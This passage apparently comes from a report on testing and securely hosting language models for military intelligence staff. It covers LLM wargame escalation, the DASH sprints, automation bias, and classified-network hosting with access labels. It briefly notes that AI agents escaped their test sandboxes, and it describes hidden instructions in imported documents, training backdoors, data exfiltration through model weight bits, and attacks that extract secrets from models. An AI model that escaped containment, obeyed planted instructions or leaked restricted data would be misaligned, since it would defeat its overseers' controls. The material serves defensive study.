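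A simulated crisis can test a model over a series of decisions, which a single multiple-choice question cannot. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash lead opposing states through simulated nuclear crises. Jensen and colleagues summarise the results: a threat was more likely to provoke escalation than to make the other side yield, and under pressure the models reduced their violence but never made concessions or withdrew. For a staff that asks for options, this last finding matters most, because a commander who receives three plans for different levels of force may not notice that none involves pulling back.

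Older experiments had similar results. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues ran wargames among invented nations with models including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Most of the models escalated suddenly and without a reliable pattern. Lamparth and colleagues compared OpenAI models with national-security experts in a wargame between the United States and China and found that the models could be more aggressive. Shrivastava and colleagues got different decisions from models by rewording a prompt or running it again. None of these models is current, but the newer studies give no reason to think the problem has gone away. The experiments also don't show how a model behaves when it summarises reports for an officer, which is much closer to what the staff's tool does.

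The staff can adapt the method to planning for its drones. Testers write each of 30 planning questions in five ways with the same meaning and ask each version five times, for a total of 750 runs. If plans differ as much between repeats of one wording as between wordings, the cause is run-to-run variation, which testers also find in factual answers. If they differ more between wordings, the staff may need a fixed form for its requests. Testers should also make changes that ought to alter the plan, such as adding an air-defence battery on the route, because a tool that always sends the drones to the same two villages would pass a test of consistency alone.

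### The Air Force's planning sprints

The best-known experiments with machine-generated military plans are the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprints for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. In each sprint, companies and a military team have about two weeks to build software for one part of battle management, and officers then try it in simulated combat.

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) describes the first DASH sprint, held in April 2025. American and Canadian battle managers worked through one scenario without help, then similar ones with the new tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) covers the second sprint, in which tools matched weapons to targets. British officers joined the third, where the task was to plan whole sequences of actions. *Human-Machine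 Teaming in Battle Management*, published by DVIDS, the US military's media service, reports the third sprint's results.

| Sprint | People without tools | With tools, or tools alone | Errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DASH-1, April 2025 | Baseline | Decisions seven times faster, three times as many valid solutions | On par with people |
| DASH-2, July 2025 | 3 plans in about 16 minutes | 10 plans in about 8 seconds | Officially on par with people; one tool's recommendations were 70% valid |
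| DASH-3, September 2025 | About 19 minutes per plan, 48% of plans valid | Under a minute, 97% of the best tool's plans valid | No hallucinations observed |

Major General Robert Claude gave the speed figures for DASH-2, as quoted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). He added that not all the machine-made plans were viable and that the faults were subtle. This fits the official finding that accuracy was "on par", since the officers made mistakes too.

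When a tool produces plans faster, people have more of them to check. According to the Department of War, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. An officer who spent a minute on each solution would need more than 100 hours to check one tool's output. If 30% were invalid, as with the tool in the table, the officer would have about 1,800 bad options to catch. Software would have to discard most of the solutions before anyone saw them, so testers should measure how well it picks the few that an officer reads.

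The DASH-3 figures of 97% and 48% have attracted the most attention and require the most caution in interpretation. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the trial, gave many of the caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026). The organisers chose problems outside the officers' normal training, gave the officers one hour and deliberately put them under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone received about 20 pages of briefing, which the officers often forgot but the best tools retained in full. The company behind the winning tool had also cleaned up the data and translated the narrative parts for its software beforehand.

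The 97% is also the score of the best of several tools, so luck may have raised it. Suppose seven tools each produce valid plans 85% of the time, and judges grade 30 plans from each. The highest score would average about 93%, even though the tools are equally good. The organisers could check for this by testing the winner again on new problems. Neither DVIDS nor Breaking Defense reports how many plans the judges graded, or whether the judges knew which plans came from machines.

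DASH-3 also left unclear whether its tools handled weather better than those in DASH-2, which had overlooked clouds. The simulation didn't fully include weather, and staff introduced its effects by hand, for example by announcing that an airfield had closed. The trial is good evidence that software can beat stressed officers at producing plans for unfamiliar problems from well-prepared data. It provides little evidence about an experienced staff doing its usual work, and Ohlund said that none of the tools was ready for operational use.

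Later trials haven't settled the matter. Host (2026), in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*, reports on a larger follow-up in May 2026. Early trends again showed faster decisions, but the analysis was still under way in July. Executive Gov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes another sprint, in which a Space Force officer headed the crew that tried the tools, but gives no performance figures. The US Army tried its planning tool, COA-GPT, with soldiers at Fort Irwin in July 2026. DVIDS's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* says the tool will produce plans in seconds rather than hours or days, but gives no results on the quality of those plans.

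### People alone, AI alone, and both together

DASH-1 compared officers with and without tools, and the headline figures from DASH-3 compare officers against a tool. A staff that intends to keep a person in charge needs results for officers alone, officers using the tool, and the tool alone. Without the last of these, nobody can tell whether the officers improve the tool's plans or make them worse.

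In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, asked companies for a system that could run all three tests. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence joined the request. As Peck reported for Military Times, the two offices want to know whether teams of people and AI achieve "better mission outcomes than either humans or AI alone". The system, which they call a harness, should accept any supplier's model and let experts assess workload and usability. It should also simulate stress and failing networks in a way testers can repeat. These simulations matter because a review that works in calm conditions may not work in a crisis.

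Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, and reviewers with enough time correct 30% of its errors but wrongly overrule 2% of its right answers. Suppose also that under time pressure they correct only 5% of the errors.

| Of 1,000 answers | AI alone | Reviewers with time | Reviewers under pressure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers from the AI | 900 | 900 | 900 |
| Right answers wrongly overruled | 0 | 18 | 18 |
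| Wrong answers corrected | 0 | 30 | 5 |
| Right after review | 900 (no review) | 912 | 887 |
| AI errors that get through | 100 | 70 | 95 |

With time, the team is right 91.2% of the time, slightly better than the AI's 90% without any review. Under pressure it is right 88.7% of the time, which is worse than the AI alone. In general, if the AI is right with probability a, reviewers catch a share c of its errors, and they overrule a share w of its right answers, the team is right with probability

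a(1 − w) + (1 − a)c

Review improves accuracy only if c is greater than wa / (1 − a). For this AI the threshold is 18%. If the supplier improves the AI to 98% accuracy, the threshold rises to 98%, because reviewers have fewer errors to catch and more right answers to spoil. The same reviewers, given time, would then lower accuracy from 98% to 96.6%. To avoid this, they would have to overrule the AI much less readily, which could also make them less likely to catch its remaining errors.

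Accuracy counts all errors equally, however, while a commander should weigh them by the harm they do. If the answers were proposals to strike, reviewers under pressure would stop five bad strikes per 1,000 proposals and block 18 good ones. The review would still be worthwhile if a bad strike did more than 3.6 times as much harm as blocking a good one, as it would if the target were a school. But 95 bad strikes would still go ahead, and reviewers working at the pace of Maven's use in Iran may have little time for each proposal.

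Small differences like these are hard to measure. To distinguish 91.2% from 90% reliably, testers would need about 9,300 answers in each group if the groups answered different questions. If they record the AI's answers first and then have reviewers work on those same answers, about 2,600 are enough, because only the answers that the reviewers change affect the comparison. The work should be spread across many reviewers, because results from ten people with 260 answers each would mostly reflect those people's individual habits.

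A smaller trial can measure the catch rate directly. Testers give reviewers 1,000 answers, including 100 that the testers know are wrong. If reviewers catch 30 of those, the true catch rate is probably between 22% and 40%. The share of wrong answers should be about the same as in real use, since reviewers who find mistakes more often than usual start looking harder.

The order of the tests can also affect the results. In DASH-1 the officers worked without tools first, so some of their later improvement may have come from practice. The staff can balance out this effect by preparing two sets of questions of similar difficulty and having half of the analysts begin with the tool and half without it. Each set appears equally often with and without the tool.

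### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output without checking it enough. People may follow a wrong recommendation, or overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning. In officials' account of the Minab strike, some personnel expected Maven to flag outdated intelligence, which is an example of the second error. Kane and Chaudhry argue that articulate recommendations with precise coordinates encourage people to defer too much. People can also trust a system too little. In a DARPA test described by The War Zone, a fighter pilot switched off an AI assistant before it could help because he was convinced it would endanger him.

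Horowitz and Kahn studied both tendencies in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft with advice from either a human analyst or an AI. Those who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public answering a survey, not intelligence officers, but the result suggests that short introductory courses could turn sceptics into people who trust the tool too much.

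In a small 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of instruction in AI diagnosed six written cases with advice from a language model. For half of the doctors, the advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. That group averaged 73%, against 85% for the others. The training evidently didn't protect them from the errors, but the trial had no untrained group, so we can't tell whether they would have done even worse without it.

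Wider research supports the arithmetic above. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments and found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. Working together tended to help when the people were better than the AI and to hurt when the AI was better, with the losses concentrated in decision-making tasks. Few of these experiments resemble a headquarters, but together they give reason not to assume that adding a reviewer helps.

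Changing the interface has worked better. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs that make people think before they accept advice, for example by showing the AI's answer only after they have made their own decision. With 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than adding explanations did. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most, so a staff that chooses its interface by user satisfaction may pick the one that reduces overreliance least.

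Satisfaction and trust are also poor measures because trust is useful only if people accept the good plans and reject the bad ones. DVIDS presents the officers' growing trust in the tools during DASH-3 as progress, and quotes a lieutenant who trusted them more after seeing "about 80% solutions". Testers can measure how well reviewers tell good plans from bad ones by comparing how often they accept right and wrong answers. Reviewers who accept 98% of the right answers and 95% of the wrong ones are approving nearly everything.

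Deciding first also takes time. Suppose it adds three minutes per answer and raises the share of the AI's errors that the staff catches from 5% to 30%. For 1,000 answers from an AI that is right 90% of the time, the staff spends 50 extra hours and catches 25 more errors, or two hours per error. That is a lot of time for routine questions about road conditions but not for the location of a minefield, so the staff could require deciding first only for questions where a mistake could get people killed.

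## Hosting the model on a classified network

Before the intelligence staff can test its tool on real reports, it needs a language model running on the Secret network. Engineers have to install the model without letting in malicious software or opening a path for classified data to leak out.

### Government cloud or local machines

The staff can run the model on its own servers or rent it in a government cloud accredited for Secret data. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 gigabytes, which a single server with several AI processors can hold. The load is modest, since 500 users asking ten questions each over a ten-hour day would send one question every seven seconds on average. Local servers keep working when the headquarters loses its long-distance connections, but the staff has to buy, patch and repair them.

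The choice also limits which models the staff can use. Some developers publish their models' weights, which anyone can copy to a local server. Suppliers of proprietary models rarely hand over the weights, so the staff would normally have to use those models as a cloud service. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) quotes the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, explaining that the May 2026 agreements cover both kinds. Some of the companies were still finalising their contracts then, and the announcements did not include a date for when the models would be available.

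### What Levels 6 and 7 require

The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs the department's networks and sets the conditions for cloud providers. The table lists the main conditions for Level 6 in DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) and what each means for the staff. SIPRNet is the US military's main Secret network.

| Subject | Condition at Level 6 | Consequence for the staff |
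| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware | Only federal users share it; software may separate one agency from another | Another agency's Secret system may run on the same machines |
| Network | A closed environment that users reach through SIPRNet or other approved circuits | The tool can't call the supplier's public service |
| Location | US jurisdiction, normally on US soil or a military base | A headquarters abroad may depend on a long connection |
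| Provider's personnel | US citizens with at least a Secret-level background investigation | Foreign engineers who built the model can't repair it there |
| Encryption | The department can encrypt stored data with keys that it alone controls | The staff can make data unreadable without the provider's help |

DISA approves individual services, not whole companies, so a chatbot that runs in another firm's approved cloud still needs its own approval. For example, AWS lists its Secret Region as approved at Level 6, but that approval doesn't automatically cover a language model that another company offers there.

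Level 7 is less clearly defined. DISA's guide covers information only up to Secret and refers readers to other policies for anything higher, and Breaking Defense calls Level 7 a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. A supplier who advertises Level 7 approval should therefore be able to name the authority that gave it and the rules that authority applied.

### Bringing in the weights

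An engineer downloads the model on an unclassified machine and must first check that the file is the one the supplier released. Engineers usually do this with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code, and compare the result with the code the supplier publishes. Changing a single parameter of the model produces a completely different code, and for a modern function such as SHA-256 nobody knows how to construct a second file with the same code. The supplier publishes the code with a digital signature. The engineer needs to get the key for checking that signature by a separate route, because an attacker who can replace the file on a download site can also replace the code and any key posted beside it.

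The staff should compute the model's hash, a code calculated from its files, after the download, after the transfer to the Secret network, and each time a server loads the model. Test results apply only to the version with the hash that was tested. Compressing the model changes the hash, so the results don't cover a compressed version.

Model files can also carry ordinary malicious software. Some common formats may contain program code that runs as soon as someone opens the file, while safer formats hold only numbers and labels. Engineers can convert a risky file on an isolated machine and import only the converted version, after recording its new identifying code. The model also needs supporting programs, which may depend on hundreds of smaller packages by other authors. A software bill of materials lists these programs and packages, so when someone finds a flaw in one, staff can check whether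 their tool uses it.

The *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) recommends such a list, along with integrity checks, code review and supply chain review. None of these would find a backdoor that an attacker planted during training, because the supplier would have signed the poisoned model without knowing about the backdoor.

### Transfers in both directions

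The file now has to move from the unclassified network to the Secret one. This is a cross-domain transfer, in which data passes between networks of different classification through a controlled gateway that inspects it. For transfers to a higher classification, the gateway can include a one-way fibre link, with a light transmitter on the unclassified side and a receiver on the Secret side. Because there is no return fibre, no data can leak back through the link. The receiver also can't send a request for missing data, so the sender adds redundant data or sends the file more than once.

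Transferring the model is easy, since its 140 gigabytes take about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second, but inspecting it is difficult. A gateway can take a text document apart, discard anything that could run as a program and rebuild the rest. It can do little with the model's 70 billion numbers, because no scanner can determine from them what the model will do, so the decision to let them in depends largely on the signature. The staff will also want to import news articles and captured documents every day, and these may contain sentences written to mislead the model. A virus scanner will let such sentences through because they are ordinary text.

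Transfers to a less classified network can leak secrets. Software can check messages with a fixed format, such as a time, a grid reference and one of 20 vehicle codes, and reject any that don't fit it. Free text from the tool needs approval from a person with the authority to release it, because a program that searches for classification markings will miss a Secret fact that the model has put in its own words.

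Facts that are harmless individually can also become sensitive when combined. Records of 12 fuel deliveries may each be unclassified, but a list of all 12 could show where an attack will start, and language models are good at compiling such lists. In its guide, DoD asks data owners, classification authorities and engineers to discuss this aggregation risk together.

Model files should almost never move from the classified network to a less classified one, because an insider could hide data in a file that still works normally. Changing the least significant bit of each parameter would probably make little difference to the model's answers, and in a model with 70 billion parameters those bits can hold 8.75 gigabytes. That is enough for all 200,000 of the staff's reports at about 44 kilobytes, or several thousand words, each.

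The staff will still need to tell the supplier about faults. If the tool misreads tables, an engineer can make up a report with a similar table, reproduce the fault on an unclassified machine and send the supplier that example.

The staff shouldn't build its own gateway. In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* made the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) responsible for testing cross-domain products and for setting the requirements through an interagency committee.

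### Cutting outside connections

Commercial software often contacts its maker to check a licence, fetch an update or report a crash. A search program may also send text to an outside service that converts it into numbers for comparison. These calls fail on an isolated network, which sometimes stops the program from working.

Engineers can find a tool's dependencies on outside connections by installing it on a disconnected test network with one extra machine that records every attempted connection. They use each function for a week, restart all the servers, and then set the clocks forward by 13 months. The clock change shows whether the model will fail to start when it can't renew an annual licence, which is much better to learn in a test than during an operation.

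A model in a government cloud can't be entirely disconnected, because users have to reach it and the provider has to maintain it. DISA generally requires a gateway between the department's network and a commercial cloud. The gateway's firewall lets in replies to requests from the department's side. With specific exceptions, it blocks traffic that starts in the cloud or in the provider's management network. The staff should know the reason for each exception and when it ends.

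In 2026, AI laboratories disclosed several incidents in which, during tests, their agents had left the environments meant to contain them. A red team should therefore try to reach the outside from the model's server, using every tool the model can call.

### Authorization to operate

A commercial cloud service needs two approvals. DISA first assesses the service and gives it a provisional authorization. The authorizing official of the organisation using the service then reviews how the staff has set up its tool and accepts the remaining risk by issuing an authorization to operate. Some services have a department-wide authorization that the official can rely on. The staff's own servers don't need a provisional authorization, but the official must assess the whole installation.

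According to DoD, the system that hosts a model needs an authorization, while the model itself needs only a cybersecurity assessment, which goes into the host's file. If scans find serious flaws, administrators fix them and engineers test the model again, because repairing the server can change how the model runs. If nobody can fix the flaws, the authorizing official can refuse to authorize the system, or accept the flaws and record the reasons.

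Adding a new model to an approved system typically requires no new authorization, though the authorizing official may demand one and should if the risk has changed. This saves months of paperwork and is probably the only way to adopt new models within 30 days of their release, as the Pentagon's AI strategy requires. But a security scan looks for known software flaws, so two models on the same server can produce identical results even if one's output contains far more made-up facts. Under the guide, authorizing officials aren't responsible for a model's performance, although they should consider it in their decisions. The staff could therefore replace its model with full security approval without anyone repeating the accuracy tests.

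The authorization can prevent this by requiring the staff to retest all five claims in the model's assurance case whenever the code of the model file changes, before users get the new version.

### The American baselines in 2026

No single American document sets out how to secure a language model on a Secret network, and the existing ones are changing. The oldest is *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, which the NSA's AI Security Center issued with the FBI, the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA and others. The security firm Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) dates it to April 2024 and says the government may revise it. DoD's guide of July 2025 is more specific to the military, but it mostly leaves programmes to choose which measures suit them. It also doesn't distinguish between classification levels, except that it refers readers to existing policies for compartmented systems.

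The standards institute NIST maintains a general catalogue of security controls and is writing "overlays" that adapt it to AI. NIST (2026) plans separate volumes for predictive AI, generative AI, developers and agents, and expects to finish them in 2027 if it has the resources. It has since renamed the project Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. The generative AI volume would cover the staff's tool, and the agents volume would also apply if the tool starts running its own searches.

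In the defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026, Congress told the Department of War to develop a security framework for the AI it buys, covering risks such as tampering, theft and insider threats. In NSPM-11, its June memorandum on AI, the White House gave the NSA, the department and the Director of National Intelligence until 3 October 2026 to submit baseline security practices for AI across the national security agencies. White House officials review these practices before publication.

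On 12 June, a week after NSPM-11, the president re-established the Committee on National Security Systems, which sets security rules for classified and other sensitive government systems. Its members are the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence, the director of the Office of Management and Budget and the director of the NSA, each of whom normally acts through a deputy or chief information officer. Under NSPM-12, agencies must comply with the committee's directives, and NIST's standards are the minimum unless the committee decides otherwise. The rules also apply to contractors who operate such systems for an agency, according to National Law Review's *New Presidential Memorandum Imposes Sweeping Cybersecurity Requirements on National Security Systems* (2026).

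The memorandum gave the committee 90 days to review its policies, including the one on cloud security, and another 90 to withdraw or align the ones it identifies. DISA's Level 6 conditions draw on these policies, so those conditions may change too. The staff should record which edition of each document its authorization relies on.

### Prompts, logs, caches and backups

A question-answering tool makes many copies of the reports it reads. Each copy has the same classification and compartments as the text it contains, even if no user sees it. If users ask 5,000 questions a day and the search program adds ten passages to the prompt for each one, a log that stores full prompts will grow by 50,000 passages a day and hold about 18 million passages after a year.

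| Copy | What it can reveal | Precaution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prompt log | The question and every passage the model received | Record which passages the model received and leave out their text |
| Answer | Facts from several reports | Mark it at the highest level, and with all the compartments, of its sources |
| Search index | Numbers from which an attacker can partly reconstruct the text | Protect it like the reports |
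| Model's cache | Recent prompts in processed form; a quick reply may show that someone sent the same text earlier | Don't share it between users with different access |
| Crash file | Whatever was in memory | Don't send it to the supplier |
| Backup | All of these, including reports that the staff has since deleted | Apply the same access rules and delete it on schedule |

A user's question to the tool may itself be secret. For example, "Which of our sources in the ministry reported the meeting?" reveals that there are sources in the ministry, whatever the tool replies. An administrator who maintains the log of questions but doesn't have access to the compartment could learn this without opening a report.

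Contracts need to be precise about who owns the logs. Under DISA's rules, the department owns the data its users put into a cloud service, including logs its own staff create, and the provider may use this data only as the contract allows. However, the provider normally owns the logs the service creates about use and management, such as those for billing or detecting malicious activity. A log of suspicious prompts could fit both descriptions, so the contract should state that prompts and answers belong to the department wherever they are stored.

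### Who can change or withdraw the model

If the model runs on the staff's own servers, only the staff's administrators can replace it. In a cloud service, the provider's administrators may be able to as well. The provider's administrators need the same kind of hardware token as other SIPRNet users, and DISA's rules provide for access that lasts only as long as a task. A security clearance makes misuse less likely but doesn't stop a well-meaning engineer from installing an update that changes the model's answers. The staff can ask that no new version run until someone on the government side has approved its code.

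NSPM-11 requires agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, although they can grant exceptions of up to a year.

The White House issued this memorandum after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the company's limits on military use. Anthropic argued that current models aren't reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance endangers civil liberties. The Pentagon wanted to decide on lawful uses itself, and it later signed agreements with eight other companies for what it called "lawful operational use". Michael said that relying on any one partner was irresponsible and that Anthropic didn't want to work with the Pentagon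 the way the Pentagon wanted. Both arguments have some force, because a developer may know weaknesses of its model that a buyer has overlooked, and a commander can't plan an operation around a tool if its maker may object halfway through.

A supplier can restrict a model in several ways, and hosting affects only some of them. Running the weights locally prevents the supplier from switching the model off or altering it remotely. Refusals that the supplier trained into the model remain, but the staff can measure them during testing before deciding whether to accept that version. Contract terms still apply wherever the model runs, and no form of hosting obliges the supplier to sell the next version.

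The government can withdraw a model too. The administration tried to ban Anthropic's technology from government work while Claude was already running on classified networks as part of Maven. Anthropic went to court, and Breaking Defense noted reports that the NSA was using the company's newer Mythos model despite the ban. A staff that loses its model overnight has the same problem whoever withdrew it. DISA requires users of outside cloud services to be able to move their data out at short notice, but the old model's test results don't apply to its replacement. To switch quickly, the staff would have to keep a second model tested and approved, at roughly the cost of a second evaluation.

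### Threats already inside the network

Isolating the network makes it harder for outsiders to get in and for data to get out. It does little to stop a cleared user who wants to steal secrets, and a good search tool can help that person find them. Reading all 200,000 reports at five minutes each would take more than eight working years, while the tool searches them in seconds and summarises the interesting ones.

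A user who gathers information through the model is harder to notice than one who opens the reports directly. Someone who opens 200 reports in an afternoon stands out in the records, but 20 questions look like normal work, even if the model reads ten different reports to answer each one. The staff should therefore count the reports the model reads for each user as well as the questions.

The search program's account is another weak point. If that account can open every report, so can anyone who takes control of it, and a mistake in the program's permission checks exposes the whole collection to ordinary users. Isolating the network also doesn't protect against false reports or hidden instructions in documents that staff have already imported. An enemy who plants a false report about a bridge succeeds if the headquarters staff believe the system's answer, even if no data leaves the network.

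### When classified data spills

Suppose someone loads a Top Secret document into the staff's Secret tool, and an analyst notices six hours later. The analyst should report the spill at once through a channel approved for Top Secret, but shouldn't forward the document as proof, because each forwarded copy is another spill. Administrators then block access to the document and preserve the logs.

At 500 questions an hour, users have asked about 3,000 since the morning. If the log records which passages the model received, the staff can quickly find the answers that drew on the report, say 14 answers to nine users. Otherwise, someone would have to check all 3,000. The staff then look for copies in the index, the caches and the midday backup, and ask the nine users whether they pasted anything into a briefing. Because those users have already read the material, security officers also have to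 speak to them and assess the damage.

A cloud provider's software spreads copies of data over many machines that other users share, so nobody can simply remove the affected disk. Where the staff controls how its data is stored, DISA instead requires cryptographic erasure, in which the staff destroys the encryption key to make every copy encrypted with it unreadable, including those in backups. If the staff controls the keys, it can do this without telling the provider that there was anything to find. This works best with a separate key for each report, because with a single key the staff would have to erase all 200,000 reports to remove one. Unencrypted copies in the memory of running machines need separate treatment. Where the provider controls the storage, it must let the staff delete single files or database fields.

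None of this is possible when someone enters classified text into a public chatbot. The government doesn't hold the keys, and if it asks the company to delete a conversation, the company learns which one matters. The Pentagon's GenAI.mil is also an unclassified platform, so entering a Secret paragraph there is a spill too, though the department has much more control over the cleanup.

The best-known public cases of people entering sensitive data into chatbots involve unclassified material. Samsung engineers pasted confidential source code into ChatGPT in 2023, and the company then banned such tools on its devices. In January 2026, Politico reported that the acting head of CISA had uploaded contracting documents marked "for official use only" to the public version of ChatGPT in summer 2025, and that the uploads had set off automated security warnings.

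Such warnings would miss many leaks from a Secret network. The network isn't connected to public websites, so a user can't paste text into them and would have to retype it, photograph the screen or write from memory. An officer who asks a chatbot at home to improve the wording of tomorrow's briefing will probably leave out the markings that the warning software scans for.

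## Limiting what each user can learn

The intelligence staff's question-answering tool has to serve all 500 users with the same language model, although some reports are in a compartment and others are closed to allied officers. Giving the model only what the user is allowed to read is safer than giving it every relevant report and telling it to keep the closed ones from allied officers. The model then can't reveal restricted reports unless it was trained on them.

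### Models with a secret to keep

In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave seven language models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and had them write a short story. A second model then read two stories and had to pick the one whose writer had been given a particular secret word. For stories by Llama 4, the second model picked correctly 79% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, although the secret word never appeared in any story. When told to avoid the whole subject, most of the story-writing models stayed so far from it that the avoidance became a clue.

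In five-paragraph essays, only Llama 4 clearly leaked the secret. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models often told the same joke whatever the secret was. A one-line answer about a bridge therefore probably reveals less than a story does. But a page-long assessment involves many more choices about what to emphasise, and a closed report could influence any of them.

*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) reports leaks that no human reader would notice. The researchers told eight commercial models to protect a number, then made unrelated requests. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the number, but software trained on patterns in each model's responses could often work it out from the ordinary answers. For Claude Opus 4.6, the software completely reconstructed 82% of four-digit numbers. Two models, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4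 nano, resisted the attack on four-digit numbers.

More detailed instructions made the leak worse. With a one-line instruction to keep the number confidential, the software got 5% of Opus's digits right, no better than guessing. With a detailed confidentiality policy, it got 64% right. A curious officer is unlikely to mount such an attack, because it takes preparation and requires knowing how long the number is. Still, the staff can't confirm that a secret is safe by checking that it doesn't appear in the answers.

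Filtering the answers has a similar weakness. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a program that deletes any run of eight words or word fragments matching a protected document. The program stopped all long verbatim copying, but an attacker who could ask three questions, adapting each to the previous reply, still recovered 48% of the hidden facts from the model Qwen3-8B.

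### No reading up, no writing down

In the 1970s David Bell and Leonard LaPadula, of the research organisation MITRE, formulated two rules for computers shared by people with different clearances. The first bars people from reading information with a higher label than their own ("no reading up"). The second bars a program that can read information with one label from writing to a place with a lower label ("no writing down"). The second rule is needed because a government may trust a cleared officer not to copy a secret into an open file but has no such reason to trust every program the officer runs.

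A label consists of a level and a set of compartments. A user may read a report if

level(user) ≥ level(report) and compartments(report) ⊆ compartments(user)

The symbol ⊆ means that the user belongs to every compartment on the report. Sometimes neither label is higher than the other. For example, users with a Top Secret clearance can't read a Secret report in a compartment they don't belong to.

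Suppose the staff's compartment is called ORCHARD. Once the model has read an ORCHARD passage, anything it writes counts as ORCHARD material. It may show the answer only to members of the compartment, and it may not keep notes that it could later use for anyone else. The staff's tool complies by starting each question with an empty memory and giving the model the same access as the user who asked it.

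A system can also reveal a secret without anyone reading or writing it, for example by taking longer to answer when there are closed reports on a subject. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer proposed a stricter standard called non-interference, which requires that what a user sees not depend on data the user isn't allowed to see. If someone adds, changes or deletes closed reports, an allied officer's answers must stay the same. Because a language model can answer the same question differently each time, testers have to check that removing the closed reports changes the answers no more than repeating the question does. The claim about "disclosure of existence" in the staff's assurance case is a practical version of this standard.

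For the mined bridge, non-interference requires the tool to answer as if nobody had reported the mines, so the staff still needs the duty officer for route questions.

### One question, from login to marking

Suppose a captain from an allied country asks the tool which bridges over a river can carry tanks. The search program uses her login to look up her clearance, nationality, compartments and duties in the personnel directory, and ignores anything she writes about herself in the question. *Privacy Conductor* (2026) describes a gate of this kind between an assistant and the stored documents. The gate applies a policy written by an accountable authority. It never reads the text of the request, so neither a persuasive user nor an instruction hidden in a document can change its decision.

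When the staff imported the reports, software split them into passages and gave each passage its report's label. Four passages are relevant to the captain's question.

| Passage | Level | Compartment | Countries allowed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Engineers' survey of the bridges | Confidential | None | Home, A, B |
| Report on drone photographs | Secret | None | Home, A |
| Interview with a prisoner | Secret | None | Home, B |
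| Agent's report of mines on one bridge | Secret | ORCHARD | Home |

The search program first excludes everything the captain is not allowed to read, including the interview and the agent's report. It then ranks the rest and sends the highest-ranked passages to the model along with her question. The model writes its answer from the survey and the photographs.

The answer needs its own label, with the highest level of any source passage, every compartment that appears on any of them, and only the countries that may read all of them. The captain's answer is Secret, and people from her own country and the home country may read it. An analyst from the home country who isn't in ORCHARD would get an answer based on the first three passages. Neither A nor B could read that answer, although each of the three passages is open to at least one of them.

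The label has to account for every passage the model received, even those the answer doesn't cite. The experiments with secret words show that a text can influence what a model writes without appearing in the output.

If several people read the answer on a screen in the briefing room, the filter should allow only what all of them may see. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, applies this rule to a personal assistant that takes part in group conversations. The assistant may use a stored item only if everyone present may see it, and if it can't identify someone, it uses only public items. A summary derived from several items may be shown only to people who may see all of those items.

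The tool also has to check permissions before it asks the user a clarifying question. If it asks whether the user means Operation Heron or Operation Kestrel, it has disclosed both names. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026), which deals with databases, therefore recommends checking permissions before showing a user the possible matches. It also recommends checking permissions for individual fields, so that a user could, for instance, see where a unit is but not who commands it.

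### Missing and wrong labels

The filter applies every label exactly, even if the label is wrong. Suppose 10,000 of the 200,000 reports should be closed to allies, but their writers forgot the restriction on 2% of those 10,000. Allied officers can then retrieve 200 reports they should not see. The tool picks out the relevant paragraph for anyone who asks about the subject, including officers who did not know the report existed.

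Security officers can look for such mistakes by relabeling a random sample of open reports without seeing the existing labels. With 200 mistakes among about 190,000 open reports, a sample of 2,000 would contain about two, and a sample of 200 would probably contain none.

Reports with no label should be visible only to the people who assign labels. If this rule removes hundreds of reports from search results, staff will be tempted to relax it, but then any report that someone forgot to label could be shown to users who are not cleared to see it.

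Software that infers permissions from the text is a poor substitute for labels. Liu and colleagues cite an AI filter that judged access by the user's role. It scored 0.89 on a measure combining missed and false detections, while a simple fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. Another filter, for confidential company information, caught only 74% of what it should have when users left the project's name out of their questions.

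### Shared indexes, caches and accounts

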